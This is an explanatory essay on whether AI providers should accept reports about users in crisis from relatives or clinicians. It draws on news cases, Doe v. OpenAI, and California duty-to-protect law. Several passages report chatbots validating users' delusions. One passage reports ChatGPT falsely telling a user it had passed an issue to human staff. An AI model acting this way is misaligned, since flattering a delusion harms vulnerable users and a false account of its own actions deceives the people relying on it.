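# Reports from relatives and clinicians about an AI user's condition

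## Who reports a user, to whom, and why

Some people become seriously unwell, or dangerous to others, during weeks of heavy conversation with an AI chatbot such as ChatGPT, Grok or Gemini. A partner, parent, former spouse, friend or sometimes a doctor may notice and want to tell the company behind the chatbot. It is not settled whether the company should accept such reports, what it should do with them, or whether the chatbot itself should take them into account.

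Here, the *user* is the person who uses the AI system and whom a report is about. The *provider* is the company that runs the system and controls the account (OpenAI for ChatGPT, xAI for Grok). The *model* is the AI that answers in a conversation. A *report* is a statement about the user's health or dangerousness that someone other than the user makes to the provider or the model. The *reporter* is whoever makes it.

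### Jim's family

Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), an investigation for The Observer newspaper, includes a family's account of Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker from the west of England. Jim started using Grok to look for ways to earn money from home. Within days he was talking to it for hours at a time, and by the spring of 2025 he believed it was alive. He stopped sleeping, talked manically and thought he was dying of a brain haemorrhage. His partner, Megan, thought he seemed drunk, though he had been sober for more than a decade.

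Over the next few weeks Jim's family called paramedics, took him to doctors and tried several emergency departments, but staff sent him home each time. Between these visits his relatives encouraged him to sit with his laptop, because nothing else kept him still. In April 2025 Jim damaged a neighbour's property to force a medical assessment, then rang the police and begged them to take him to jail. He entered a psychiatric facility that day under the Mental Health Act, the law that allows compulsory detention in England. His doctors now believe that long chatbot use brought on a psychotic episode, but it took months for anyone to link the two.

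A reporting channel at xAI would probably not have helped this family in those weeks. They had no idea the laptop might be the problem ("We wouldn't have thought" of it, his sister said), so they had no reason to look for a reporting form. Such a channel can only help people who already suspect the chatbot.

Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) draws on interviews with users' mothers, sisters, friends and former wives. One mother had tried to reach OpenAI through the app about her son's crisis but got no response. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) counted nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Journalists gathered these cases, so the evidence shows that such crises happen but gives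 little indication of how often.

### What a relative sees and what a provider sees

Relatives can see changes in a user's health and home life that may not show up in a chat. One woman told Futurism that her husband had quit his job, forgotten to eat, lost weight fast and stayed up all night with the chatbot. Another said her sister, who had been stable on schizophrenia medication for years, stopped taking it after announcing that ChatGPT had told her she was not schizophrenic. Friends can notice problems too. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* begins with a man who offered to look over a friend's programming project and found that none of the code made sense.

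The provider holds the user's conversations, which can contain things the user tells nobody at home. Sophie Rottenberg, aged 29, told her parents she was anxious and sleeping badly, which they attributed to her job hunt. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) reports that she confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but kept them from her therapist, her parents and her best friend. She later died by suicide. Her parents could have told OpenAI about the sleeplessness, but OpenAI already had the more urgent information.

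The two kinds of knowledge are most useful together. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) gives the example of a user who enthusiastically says they can drive around the clock because they realised they were invincible after two nights without sleep. OpenAI conceded that ChatGPT might take this for play and go along with it. A wife who knows that her husband really has been awake for two nights, and that he has the car keys, could make clear that he is serious. According to the Pulitzer Center article, Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, found a similar weakness when he tested Grok with a simulated user. Grok often treated disturbing messages as role-play and never checked whether they were.

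This division is not clean, since some relatives have screenshots of the chats and users do mention their sleep and their pills to the model. A provider may also store conversations without reading them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching chats for signs of self-harm or distress. One of the first signs of trouble came that March, when Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails from users describing incredible conversations with ChatGPT. These users were writing about themselves, so their emails are not reports in the sense used here, but the company learned something from them that its own monitoring had missed.

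OpenAI has since built much more detection. Its *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag worrying activity and trained staff who then read the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. This somewhat weakens the case for outside reports, since software may now catch what a relative would have reported. But the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material, and reading chats will not reveal a missed dose that the user never mentions.

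### How many users may be affected

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of active users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had some 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares come to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

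OpenAI warned that the figures were an initial analysis and might change materially as its definitions and methods improved. It added that small differences in measurement have a large effect on the totals because these conversations are so rare, and that some users appear in more than one category. The detection system also has to tolerate false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases. OpenAI compared this to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

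Members of OpenAI's expert council on well-being do not know how the company arrived at the psychosis figure, according to the Pulitzer Center article, and OpenAI has not published its detection methods. The estimates also count people who show signs of illness while using ChatGPT, many of whom might have shown the same signs without it.

Even so, the order of magnitude matters when designing a reporting channel. If a relative of one in a hundred of those 560,000 people wrote in, OpenAI would have 5,600 reports to read each week, plus any mistaken ones.

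### Whether chatbots cause psychosis

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed clinical evidence among these cases. It describes a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania, who took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and an antidepressant. After 36 hours without sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. She came to wonder whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. Over another sleepless night, she pressed the chatbot to "unlock" him.

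ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that a full download of his consciousness was impossible. But it also produced a list of his "digital footprints", described "digital resurrection tools" as emerging, and assured her that she was not crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and convinced that she could communicate with him. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

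Three months later she relapsed. By then her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had resumed long conversations with ChatGPT, and she had lost more sleep because of air travel. Her delusions returned even though her account had moved to the newer GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

Pierre and colleagues conclude that new psychosis can emerge "in the setting of" immersive chatbot use, and the case would not support a much stronger claim. Both episodes involved sleep loss and stimulants, and the relapse also followed the end of antipsychotic treatment, so it is impossible to tell what the chatbot contributed by itself. The chat logs do show that the chatbot reinforced the delusion after it had begun. Ragy Girgis, a psychiatrist at Columbia University who studies psychosis, made a similar distinction to Futurism, saying that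 a chatbot may worsen a psychosis that something else started.

How much a chatbot reinforces a user's delusions seems to depend on the model. In the Nicholls tests, Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated a simulated user's delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing. Because the user was simulated, the tests cannot measure how many people the models' behaviour harms.

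A report can be useful even if nobody knows whether the conversations caused the user's illness. Knowing that a user is already psychotic can help prevent the model from agreeing with the next delusion. The cause matters more when a provider is considering closing the user's account. Doing so protects someone whom the conversations are making worse, but it may achieve very little for a user whose illness has another source.

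### The routes open to a relative in 2026

Almost everyone in the cases Futurism heard about was using ChatGPT, so OpenAI's reporting channels matter most. OpenAI has several, but none is designed for a worried relative of an adult user.

- **Content complaints.** OpenAI explains on a help page how to report conversations, shared links, custom chatbots, advertisements and forum posts. Each option concerns a piece of content, and there is none for concern about a person. To flag a message in an ordinary chat, the relative would need to be inside the user's account. OpenAI's *How do I report harmful or illegal content in a shared link?* allows complaints from people who have not signed in, but the user must first have shared the conversation.
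- **The web form.** OpenAI's *Report Content* takes links to the material and has room for further information, where a relative could describe a crisis. The sender must attest that the statement is truthful and made in good faith.
- **Parental controls.** A parent can link an account to a teenager's, with the teenager's permission. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that parents cannot read the chats by default but may get an alert if software and human reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. The alert travels from OpenAI to the parent. The parents of a 26-year-old have no equivalent, unless their child has named one of them in advance through the Trusted Contact feature.
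- **Emergency services.** OpenAI tells anyone worried about another person's safety to contact local emergency services or a crisis helpline. This is sound advice when someone is in immediate danger. Jim's family had already followed it, repeatedly.

Promised guardrails for teenagers did not work as described when the non-profit Common Sense Media tested them, according to Dupré (2026) in *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds*.

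OpenAI rarely replied to complaints sent through the web form in the one test available. In September 2025, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and used the form to complain about 20 harmful ChatGPT responses. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* records one reply within two weeks, which did not identify the complaint it answered. The test is more than a year old and measured only replies, so OpenAI's staff may have read the other 19 complaints. But a mother who had used the form to write about her son and received no reply would have had no way to tell whether anyone had seen her message.

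The French provider Mistral AI also has a form, and its *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* concerns content that breaks the company's rules or the law. Other providers run their own systems, so a relative of a Grok or Claude user may find a different process.

Some people complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. It received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in roughly a year, which a journalist obtained through a public records request for Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. Many concerned ordinary matters such as cancelling a subscription. But in March 2025, a mother in Utah told the FTC that her son was having a delusional breakdown, and that ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him his parents were dangerous. She had not contacted OpenAI because she could not find a phone number for it.

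Her complaint is the only one from a relative among those Gizmodo printed, and the FTC's redactions made it impossible to check. It is weak evidence of how many relatives want a reporting channel, but better evidence of what happens when a relative can't find one. She sent an urgent message about one person's health to an agency that regulates business practices.

A user in Pennsylvania reported that ChatGPT, when asked to compile and save their writing, repeatedly said it had passed the issue to human support staff, but later said it had contacted nobody. A relative who types a warning into the chat window could get the same false assurance. Telling the model does not alert the provider unless the provider has built a connection between them.

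### Refusing, listening, acting and telling

Suppose the Utah mother had found an address and written to OpenAI. The company could have *refused* the report by telling her that it does not take information about users from third parties and pointing her to emergency services. It could have *listened* by having someone read the message and perhaps keep it with the account. It could have *acted* by having a reviewer open the son's recent conversations, making the model more careful with him, or limiting his account. And it could have *told her something back*, ranging from a simple confirmation that it had received her message to what her son had been writing.

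Considering a report, acting on it, and telling the reporter the result are separate decisions, though people often argue about them together. A provider can consider a report and then do nothing because the message is vague or the conversations look ordinary. According to OpenAI's account of its safety work, its reviewers already dismiss some automated flags as low risk after looking at the context. A provider can also act without telling the reporter. Under the rules of its content form, OpenAI promises the sender a receipt and, if it takes action, informs the owner of the content. A mother who used that form might never learn the result, even if OpenAI took action against her son's content and told him.

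A provider can tell a relative something without handing over a transcript. OpenAI's alerts to parents, for example, warn them without giving them access to the teenager's chats. A provider could also acknowledge a relative's report without confirming that the person reported has an account.

If the four are kept separate, each objection applies more narrowly. A controlling ex-husband might use a report to find out what his former wife tells a chatbot, which is a strong reason to tell him nothing but not a reason to leave his message unread. He might also lie to get her account closed, which is a reason not to act on his word alone, and a provider could meet that objection by checking the conversations first. Neither objection applies to a provider that reads the message, finds nothing to support it and leaves the account as it was.

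Accepting these reports still carries a legal risk for the provider. If it has read a credible warning and the user goes on to hurt someone, it can no longer claim that it didn't know, so a cautious company lawyer might prefer that the company never receive the warning.

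## What a provider owes after a warning

In November 2025 a woman in San Francisco sent OpenAI a warning of this kind. She wrote that her former boyfriend was stalking her, and that ChatGPT was helping him do it and feeding his delusions. Two months later police arrested him on felony charges. She is now suing the company under the name Jane Doe. In *Doe v. OpenAI*, she asks the court to decide what a provider owes after an outsider warns it about a user.

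No trial has tested the facts, so what follows about the man, and about what OpenAI knew of him, is Doe's account. Most of it comes from the *Complaint* (2026) that her law firm, Edelson PC, filed on 9 April 2026. Doe had no access to the man's chats when she sued, so her lawyers reconstructed events from the documents he sent her, his descriptions of his conversations, emails to OpenAI on which he had copied her, and the changes she saw in him.

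### Doe v. OpenAI by date

The man was a 53-year-old Silicon Valley entrepreneur. After months of heavy use of GPT-4o, he allegedly came to believe that he had invented a cure for sleep apnea. In July 2025 Doe urged him to stop relying on ChatGPT and see a mental health professional, and he answered that ChatGPT now scored him "a level 10 in sanity". Doe alleges that after their break-up he used ChatGPT to write dozens of clinical-style reports on her character. One listed his integrity score as 96% and hers as 26%. He sent the reports to her family, friends, colleagues and clients.

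On 28 August 2025 OpenAI told him it was deactivating his account for activity it labelled "Mass Casualty Weapons". He appealed, and later that day OpenAI replied that it had carefully reviewed the account, was upholding the decision and would consider no further appeal. The next day it said the deactivation had been a mistake, apologised and restored his access. Doe knows about this exchange only because he was blind-copying her on his emails.

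Doe's lawyers treat the reversal as one of OpenAI's worst errors. Nathan Mubasher, an outside attorney quoted in the Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*, found it the most striking claim in the suit because a person made that decision "with full information". But nobody outside OpenAI knows what information the reviewer had. Doe's lawyers allege that the account already contained chats titled "Violence list expansion" and "Fetal suffocation calculation", but elsewhere in the complaint they use the same titles as evidence that the user got worse after OpenAI let him back in. Doe knows the titles from a screenshot he sent her around 25 September, four weeks after the reinstatement, and the screenshot alone can't establish when either chat began.

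The second title may also be less sinister than it looks. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh guessed that it referred to the man's theory that mothers with sleep apnea deprive their babies of oxygen in the womb. The complaint supports that guess, since its list of the man's files includes a paper on this subject. So the August flag may have been a false alarm about weapons, and the reviewer may have been right to restore the account, even if the man was a danger to Doe.

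OpenAI then allegedly received much plainer signs. While trying to get his paid subscription back, the man sent its Trust and Safety team a link to one of his reports on Doe, which gave her full name. The team replied on 31 August with advice about logging in to the correct account. He wrote back that this was a matter of life or death, and that he was writing 215 scientific papers so fast that he had no time to read them.

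On 13 November the man emailed OpenAI about a conspiracy in the medical literature, again copying Doe. She forwarded his message the same day with her own warning to the same two addresses, for Trust and Safety and general support. She gave his name and email address and called him her "ex-boyfriend and stalker". She wrote that he had spent seven months using ChatGPT to humiliate her, and described a report, sent to her relatives, friends and managers, that scored her 31.2 out of 120. She said the tool let him produce far more material than he could alone, and that its authoritative-looking documents confirmed his delusions and made him more extreme and unpredictable. She asked OpenAI to ban him permanently and offered to talk or send documents immediately.

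Doe received a reply the next day from the general support address, signed only "Jomar". It called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and said OpenAI was carefully reviewing it. Doe alleges that she heard nothing more.

Doe's lawyers allege in the complaint that OpenAI did nothing. In Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026), a request for an emergency order filed the next day, they allege more carefully that it took "no action she could see". Her evidence supports only this narrower claim. An OpenAI reviewer may have read her message, opened the user's account and decided that his conduct did not justify a ban. The company may have made the model more cautious with him, or nobody may have read the full message. Doe would have heard nothing in any of these cases. Her lawyers do allege that his account was still active in April, which would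 rule out a lasting ban.

The explicit threats came after her warning. In late December, Doe alleges, the man left voicemails, warning in one that she was running out of time to walk away "with your legs intact". On 31 December he had ChatGPT convert a message into Base64, a common way of encoding data as plain text, and sent it to her and her family. The decoded message stated that she had disappeared and that he had no evidence she was alive. On 6 January 2026 he texted to ask who was going to kill her.

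Police arrested him later that month, and prosecutors charged him with four felony counts of communicating bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. The criminal court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On 8 April it ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him there from jail, and the charges were no longer pending.

### Where the case stands

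On the day of that order, Doe's lawyers asked OpenAI to ban the man, tell her if he tried to return, warn the police and any other targets, and hand over his chats. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI agreed to suspend his account and take some steps against new ones, but did not commit to the rest. OpenAI says it suspended him on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with its email of 14 November, unless "the situation" means his release from custody.

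On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May about a longer injunction, and to give the user's chat logs to Doe's lawyers by 17 April. Someone reporting a user's condition could hardly have obtained those logs by asking. The order, the latest reported, was temporary and did not decide whether OpenAI had owed Doe anything in November.

OpenAI's lawyers objected at the hearing that cutting a person off from ChatGPT for every purpose could violate the First Amendment. They cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a 2017 Supreme Court decision striking down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social media. Volokh took the objection seriously, partly because the man was not a party and nobody spoke for him, but he saw no First Amendment problem if OpenAI chose on its own to close an account. A mistaken suspension would harm the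 user, even if, as Doe's lawyers had argued, it would not burden OpenAI.

Other cases may settle the question of duty before Doe's does. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together earlier suits against OpenAI from Los Angeles and San Francisco. According to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, families were still suing the company in San Francisco on 1 December 2026, and its legal responsibility was still undecided.

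### The duty California gave therapists

American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. Someone who overhears a threat in a bar, for example, usually has no legal duty to warn the target. The main exception applies to someone who has a "special relationship" with either the dangerous person or the person in danger. The best-known example comes from California.

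In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's hospital that he meant to kill a young woman when she returned from Brazil. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They held him briefly, found him rational, and released him after he promised to stay away from her. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her that October.

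In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), a suit brought by the parents of a woman killed by a patient, the California Supreme Court held that a therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim if the therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. The court's earlier opinion, in 1974, had described a duty to warn. Under the 1976 ruling, a warning is one way to meet the duty to protect, and depending on the case a therapist may need to call the police or arrange for the patient to enter hospital.

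The campus police were not held liable. They knew about the threat and had briefly detained Poddar, but the court found that they had no special relationship with him or with Tarasoff.

Therapists complained that the "should have determined" part required them to predict violence, which they could not do reliably. In 1985 California's legislature narrowed the rule. Under section 43.92 of the Civil Code, a psychotherapist is liable only if the patient "has communicated" to them a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. The section also protected therapists from suit if they made reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

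### A father's telephone call

Section 43.92 did not address threats that a therapist learns of from someone other than the patient. That question came up after a killing in 2001, and it is the closest California law has come to the case of a worried relative who contacts a provider.

Gene Colello, a former Los Angeles police officer, had been seeing a therapist, David Goldstein, for about four years. His long relationship with Diana Williams had ended, and he was in despair because she was seeing Keith Ewing. One evening in June 2001, by his father's account, Colello asked to borrow a gun. When his father refused, Colello said he would find another and kill her new boyfriend. His father called Goldstein, who urged him to take Colello to hospital. Colello went in voluntarily that night. The next day a hospital psychiatrist decided to discharge him, although Goldstein asked for him to stay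 longer. The day after that, Colello shot Ewing dead and then killed himself. Goldstein had not warned Ewing or the police.

Ewing's parents sued, and Goldstein won at first because Colello had never made the threat to him directly. The Court of Appeal reversed that result in *Ewing v. Goldstein* (2004). It held that when a relative passes on a threat to help with the patient's therapy, the law should treat it as a communication from the patient. The court based this partly on privilege, the rule that keeps therapy conversations out of court. Privilege can already cover what close relatives tell a therapist to help with treatment, because therapists often need their help. The court also considered the purpose of the 1985 law, which was to protect therapists who failed to foresee violence. It saw no reason to extend that protection to a therapist who actually believed that someone was about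 to be hurt, whoever had told them.

Goldstein would therefore be liable only if the father's words had actually led him to believe that Colello posed a risk of grave bodily injury to an identifiable person. In the companion case, *Ewing v. Northridge Hospital Medical Center* (2004), the same court applied this test to the hospital, where the father had also spoken to staff. It added that a jury could decide without expert testimony whether a clinician had heard a threat and believed it.

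Critics pointed to the wording of section 43.92, which refers to a threat that "the patient" has communicated. They also had practical objections. A therapist can question a patient for an hour but may have only a few minutes on the telephone with a relative, who may be frightened, mistaken or vindictive. A therapist afraid of being sued might pass on thin hearsay to the police, at the patient's expense. (Doctors' confidentiality rules, which a later section covers, limit what they may disclose but not what they may hear.)

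Robert Weinstock and fellow forensic psychiatrists made a different complaint in *Back to the Past in California* (2006). They argued that after *Ewing*, the courts were treating the safe course in section 43.92 as the only one, so a therapist who had arranged a hospital admission could still lose a lawsuit for not having made two phone calls. On that reading, the duty to protect had become a duty to warn again. Goldstein took the father seriously and got Colello into hospital within hours, which may well have been a better response than ringing Ewing and leaving Colello at home.

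The legislature amended the section, effective 2007, so that warning the victim and the police again protected a therapist from liability but was not the only acceptable response. Effective 2013, it also replaced "duty to warn and protect" with "duty to protect", saying it meant to change only the name. It did not change the holding that a relative's words can count.

### From a therapist to a company that controls an account

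OpenAI did not treat Doe's former boyfriend, so neither *Tarasoff* nor *Ewing* applies to it directly. Her lawyers at Edelson PC seem to know this, since they cited neither case in the application for an emergency order. It is harder to say whether the reasons behind those decisions also apply to a provider.

In some ways, the case for a duty to act on a warning is stronger for a provider than for a therapist. A therapist hears only what a patient chooses to say in an hour a week, and so has little to check a call like the one from Colello's father against. A provider may hold months of the user's own words, written at all hours, and can open the account to read them. It can also make the model more careful or end the user's access.

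*Tarasoff* weighs against basing a special relationship on a provider's control over its users, since the campus police's control over Poddar did not create one. But the officers held him only briefly, whereas a provider's control lasts as long as the account. *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* is a closer comparison. Athletes whom a coach had sexually abused sued the bodies that oversaw their sport. The Court of Appeal found that USA Taekwondo had a special relationship with the coach because it could bar him from coaching, but that the US Olympic Committee, which was a step further removed, did not. In 2021, the California Supreme Court said that a court must first find a special relationship or some other source of duty, and may then still decide that policy reasons weigh against imposing a duty. A lawyer for someone in Doe's position could argue that OpenAI has the same kind of relationship with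 its users as USA Taekwondo had with its coaches.

The weakness of that argument is that a ban removes a coach's dangerous access to athletes but leaves a ChatGPT user with the same means and motive to do harm. He can also open an account with another provider within minutes. A provider can't examine anyone or send them to hospital. And *Tarasoff* held therapists to the standards of their profession, while people who review chats for a technology company have no comparable standards for a court to apply.

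*Ewing* applies only in part, because the court tied its holding to messages that advance a patient's therapy, and a provider has no therapy to advance. But the court's more general point does not depend on therapy. If the person in charge comes to believe that someone is in serious danger, it should matter little whether the information came from the user or from his father.

Even if a court applied the therapists' rule to OpenAI in full, Doe might not win on her November message. As quoted in the complaint, the message described stalking, humiliation and delusions that were making the man unpredictable, but it did not report a threat of physical violence, which section 43.92 requires. The voicemails about her legs and the text about killing her came weeks later. Under such a rule, her case would depend heavily on what his chats contained by November and whether anyone at OpenAI read them.

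A duty to warn would also have done little for her. She already knew that the man was dangerous and had told OpenAI so herself. She wanted the company to use its control over his account, which fits a duty to protect much better. If the law comes to impose a duty on providers, the most defensible version would require them only to read the report, compare it with the account, and take reasonable steps within their own power if the two agree. A duty to predict which users will turn violent would require more of providers than California now requires of psychotherapists.

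### Negligence and negligent entrustment

Doe's lawyers, Edelson PC, chose theories that do not require a special relationship. For ordinary negligence, they relied on *Lugtu v. California Highway Patrol* (2001), in which an officer had pulled a car over onto the central median of a freeway, where a truck hit it. The California Supreme Court held that the general duty of care includes a duty not to expose people to unreasonable danger from the foreseeable conduct of others. The officer owed that duty because he had chosen where the car stopped.

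Doe's lawyers say the same of OpenAI, alleging that it designed a model that agreed with the man's delusions, restored his account after flagging it, and then ignored her. The first two claims concern OpenAI's actions, but her complaint about November concerns a failure to act, and by itself it fits *Lugtu* poorly. If a duty arises only where the provider has made matters worse, a report made through any channel is mainly evidence of what the company knew. A provider whose model had consistently pushed back against a delusional user might then owe a reporter nothing, however clear the warning.

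The lawyers' other theory, *negligent entrustment*, usually concerns cars and guns. Someone who lends a car to a friend they know is drunk can be liable for the crash, because they supplied a dangerous thing to a person they had reason to think would misuse it. The lender doesn't have to be the driver's doctor or know the victim. Edelson PC argues that OpenAI controlled access to ChatGPT, knew from its own flag and later from Doe that this user was misusing it, and kept supplying it.

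This theory gives a report more weight than *Lugtu* does. The danger comes from continuing to supply something after learning who has it, so the message of 13 November could by itself turn an innocent supply into a negligent one. The theory also fits how relatives tend to think about the problem. A mother who asks a provider to do something about her son's account is more or less asking it to take away his access.

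The first difficulty is that an online account may not be a "thing" that someone can entrust. An owner who lends a car gives up control of it, while ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers and answers one message at a time. A court could reject the analogy because of this difference, or it could expect more of OpenAI because the company keeps control of ChatGPT throughout.

Another problem is what OpenAI knew. In August it had flagged the man for something related to weapons and deactivated his account, then called the deactivation a mistake without retracting the finding behind it. Doe also told OpenAI about stalking. A jury would have to decide whether OpenAI should have realized from the finding and Doe's report together what he was likely to do next.

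Causation may be the hardest part, and the strength of the link varies from one harm to another. ChatGPT allegedly wrote the fake clinical reports, and he could hardly have produced dozens without it, so that link is fairly strong. He didn't need a chatbot to leave a voicemail, and many free tools can encode a sentence in Base64. His lasting anger at Doe may have come from the chats, his illness or the end of the relationship. His chat logs could show how far ChatGPT encouraged that anger, but not how he would have behaved without ChatGPT.

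### What OpenAI argues, and what it knew in Canada

OpenAI's reported position on its duty to outsiders comes from another case. In April 2025 a gunman opened fire at Florida State University, and the widow of one of the men he killed has sued the company in federal court. PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting* reports that she claims, among other things, that the alleged gunman asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest and that OpenAI should have built the system to alert someone. OpenAI has publicly responded that ChatGPT gave facts widely available online and did not encourage anything illegal.

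OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the lawsuit over the FSU shooting. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, the company argued that it could not have known what the shooter was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's reply that the First Amendment does not protect the company either.

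A company's argument that it did not know of a danger is strongest when it has only the chats, because thousands of innocent people ask when a building is busy. A credible message from the user's sister would greatly weaken that argument. It would not affect the argument that the company had no duty to act, since a person can know of a danger and have no legal obligation to respond. In Doe's case, OpenAI would struggle to claim complete ignorance after its own email of 14 November, so the absence of a duty is probably its better defence.

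The shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 shows how much a provider can know without any outside report. OpenAI's systems had flagged the shooter's account for violent content in June 2025, and the company had banned it. Staff discussed telling the Canadian police but decided that the chats did not show a credible and imminent plan, which was the company's threshold for a referral. OpenAI contacted the police only after the killings, and it later found that the shooter had opened a second account. On 26 February it wrote to the Canadian government promising to strengthen its referrals, set up direct contacts with police and get better at catching people who evade its safeguards. In Doe's case, Edelson PC quotes that letter to argue that she wants only what OpenAI had already promised a foreign government. But the promises concern what OpenAI tells the police, and would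 do little for a relative who wants to report a user to OpenAI.

### Whether liability discourages listening

Suppose that a provider is liable only if it had notice of the danger. A company that opens a channel for relatives will receive thousands of messages, nearly all of them about people who will never hurt anyone. Its reviewers will misjudge a few of the messages about people who will. In each of those cases, the victim's lawyers will find a dated email and a reply calling the report serious. A rival that published no contact address could tell the jury that it did not know of the danger. The rule would therefore expose a company that accepts reports to more legal risk than one that doesn't, even if it prevents more harm.

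The belief test from *Ewing* would make the problem worse. If liability depends on what the provider's staff actually believed, the provider is safest when no one opens the account. It could thank the reporter, file the message and avoid forming any view. Doe's allegations describe conduct that would look the same from outside, though they do not show that OpenAI had this motive.

Griffin Edwards, an economist, looked for a similar effect among therapists in *Doing Their Duty* (2014). States adopted their versions of the *Tarasoff* rule at different times. Some made warnings mandatory, some permitted them, and others had no rule. Edwards compared homicide rates within each state before and after its rule changed, using states whose rules had not changed at that time to account for national trends. He estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicides by about 5%. His explanation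 is that patients with violent thoughts may avoid treatment or keep quiet about them, and that therapists may avoid dangerous patients or not ask questions whose answers would oblige them to act.

If that estimate is right, a rule meant to save lives led to many deaths, but the estimate is surprisingly large. The laws affect only people who are in treatment or might have sought it. If that group committed one homicide in ten, its killings would have to rise by half to raise the total by 5%. States also did not adopt the rules at random, and homicide rates were changing sharply in different places for other reasons, including the crack cocaine trade of the 1980s. Econometricians have since shown that this kind of before-and-after comparison can mislead when laws take effect in different years and their effects build up over time. Researchers also cannot tell from state totals whether any therapist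 turned a patient away.

The study supports taking the incentive seriously more than it supports any particular number. It concerns a duty to disclose what patients say, so it applies more directly to disclosing what users type than to receiving reports from relatives. If people came to think that ChatGPT would pass their worst thoughts to the police, some would stop typing them, and the provider would lose the evidence it needs to check a relative's report. A provider that read reports but rarely told outsiders about them would run much less of this risk.

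Refusing to accept reports is also a weaker defence than it seems. OpenAI had no form for someone in Doe's position, but she reported her concerns through two ordinary email addresses. A company with hundreds of millions of customers can't avoid having a contact address, and its own monitoring may already have given it notice, as in Tumbler Ridge. Doe's entrustment claim also covers what OpenAI should have known, so a court that accepted it might treat deliberate ignorance as part of the negligence.

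The law could reduce the incentive further by protecting providers that handle reports properly. California did something like this for therapists in 1985, when it paired a narrow duty with a clear way to discharge it. AI providers currently have neither, so if a provider accepts a report and the user later hurts someone, no statute specifies which steps would have been enough. A similar law might protect a company that read a report promptly, checked it against the account, recorded its reasons and acted on what it found, even if it turned out to be wrong. It would not protect a company that had no channel for reports or left them unread.

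The terms of any legal protection would matter because companies would do whatever the law rewarded. If suspending an account were enough to earn protection, providers would have a strong incentive to suspend every user who was reported, even falsely. After *Ewing*, there was a similar risk that a therapist's duty would be reduced to making two phone calls, whether or not they were the best way to keep people safe. Protection should therefore require the provider to check the report, and it should cover a reasonable decision to leave the account alone.

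## What medical confidentiality lets relatives and clinicians say

A provider that would rather not hear from relatives can also cite the user's privacy. Doctors have often given families the same answer, but it is based on a misunderstanding. Confidentiality restricts only what a doctor tells other people about a patient, so it doesn't stop anyone from giving the doctor information.

The clearest version of this rule is in paragraph 39 of *Confidentiality*, guidance from the General Medical Council, which regulates UK doctors. Doctors should not cite confidentiality as a reason to refuse to listen when someone close to a patient wants to discuss concerns about the patient's health without involving the patient, since the information might help them care for the patient. An endnote defines disclosure as passing information about a patient to anyone other than the patient, for any purpose.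 When a wife rings her husband's doctor to say he is drinking, the doctor can therefore listen without disclosing anything.

The council spelled this out when it revised the guidance in 2017. Its assistant director of standards, Mary Agnew, said in Pulse Today's *What do I need to know about the updated GMC Confidentiality guidance?* that some doctors had been reluctant to hear from patients' families and friends, citing confidentiality.

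### How a doctor should listen

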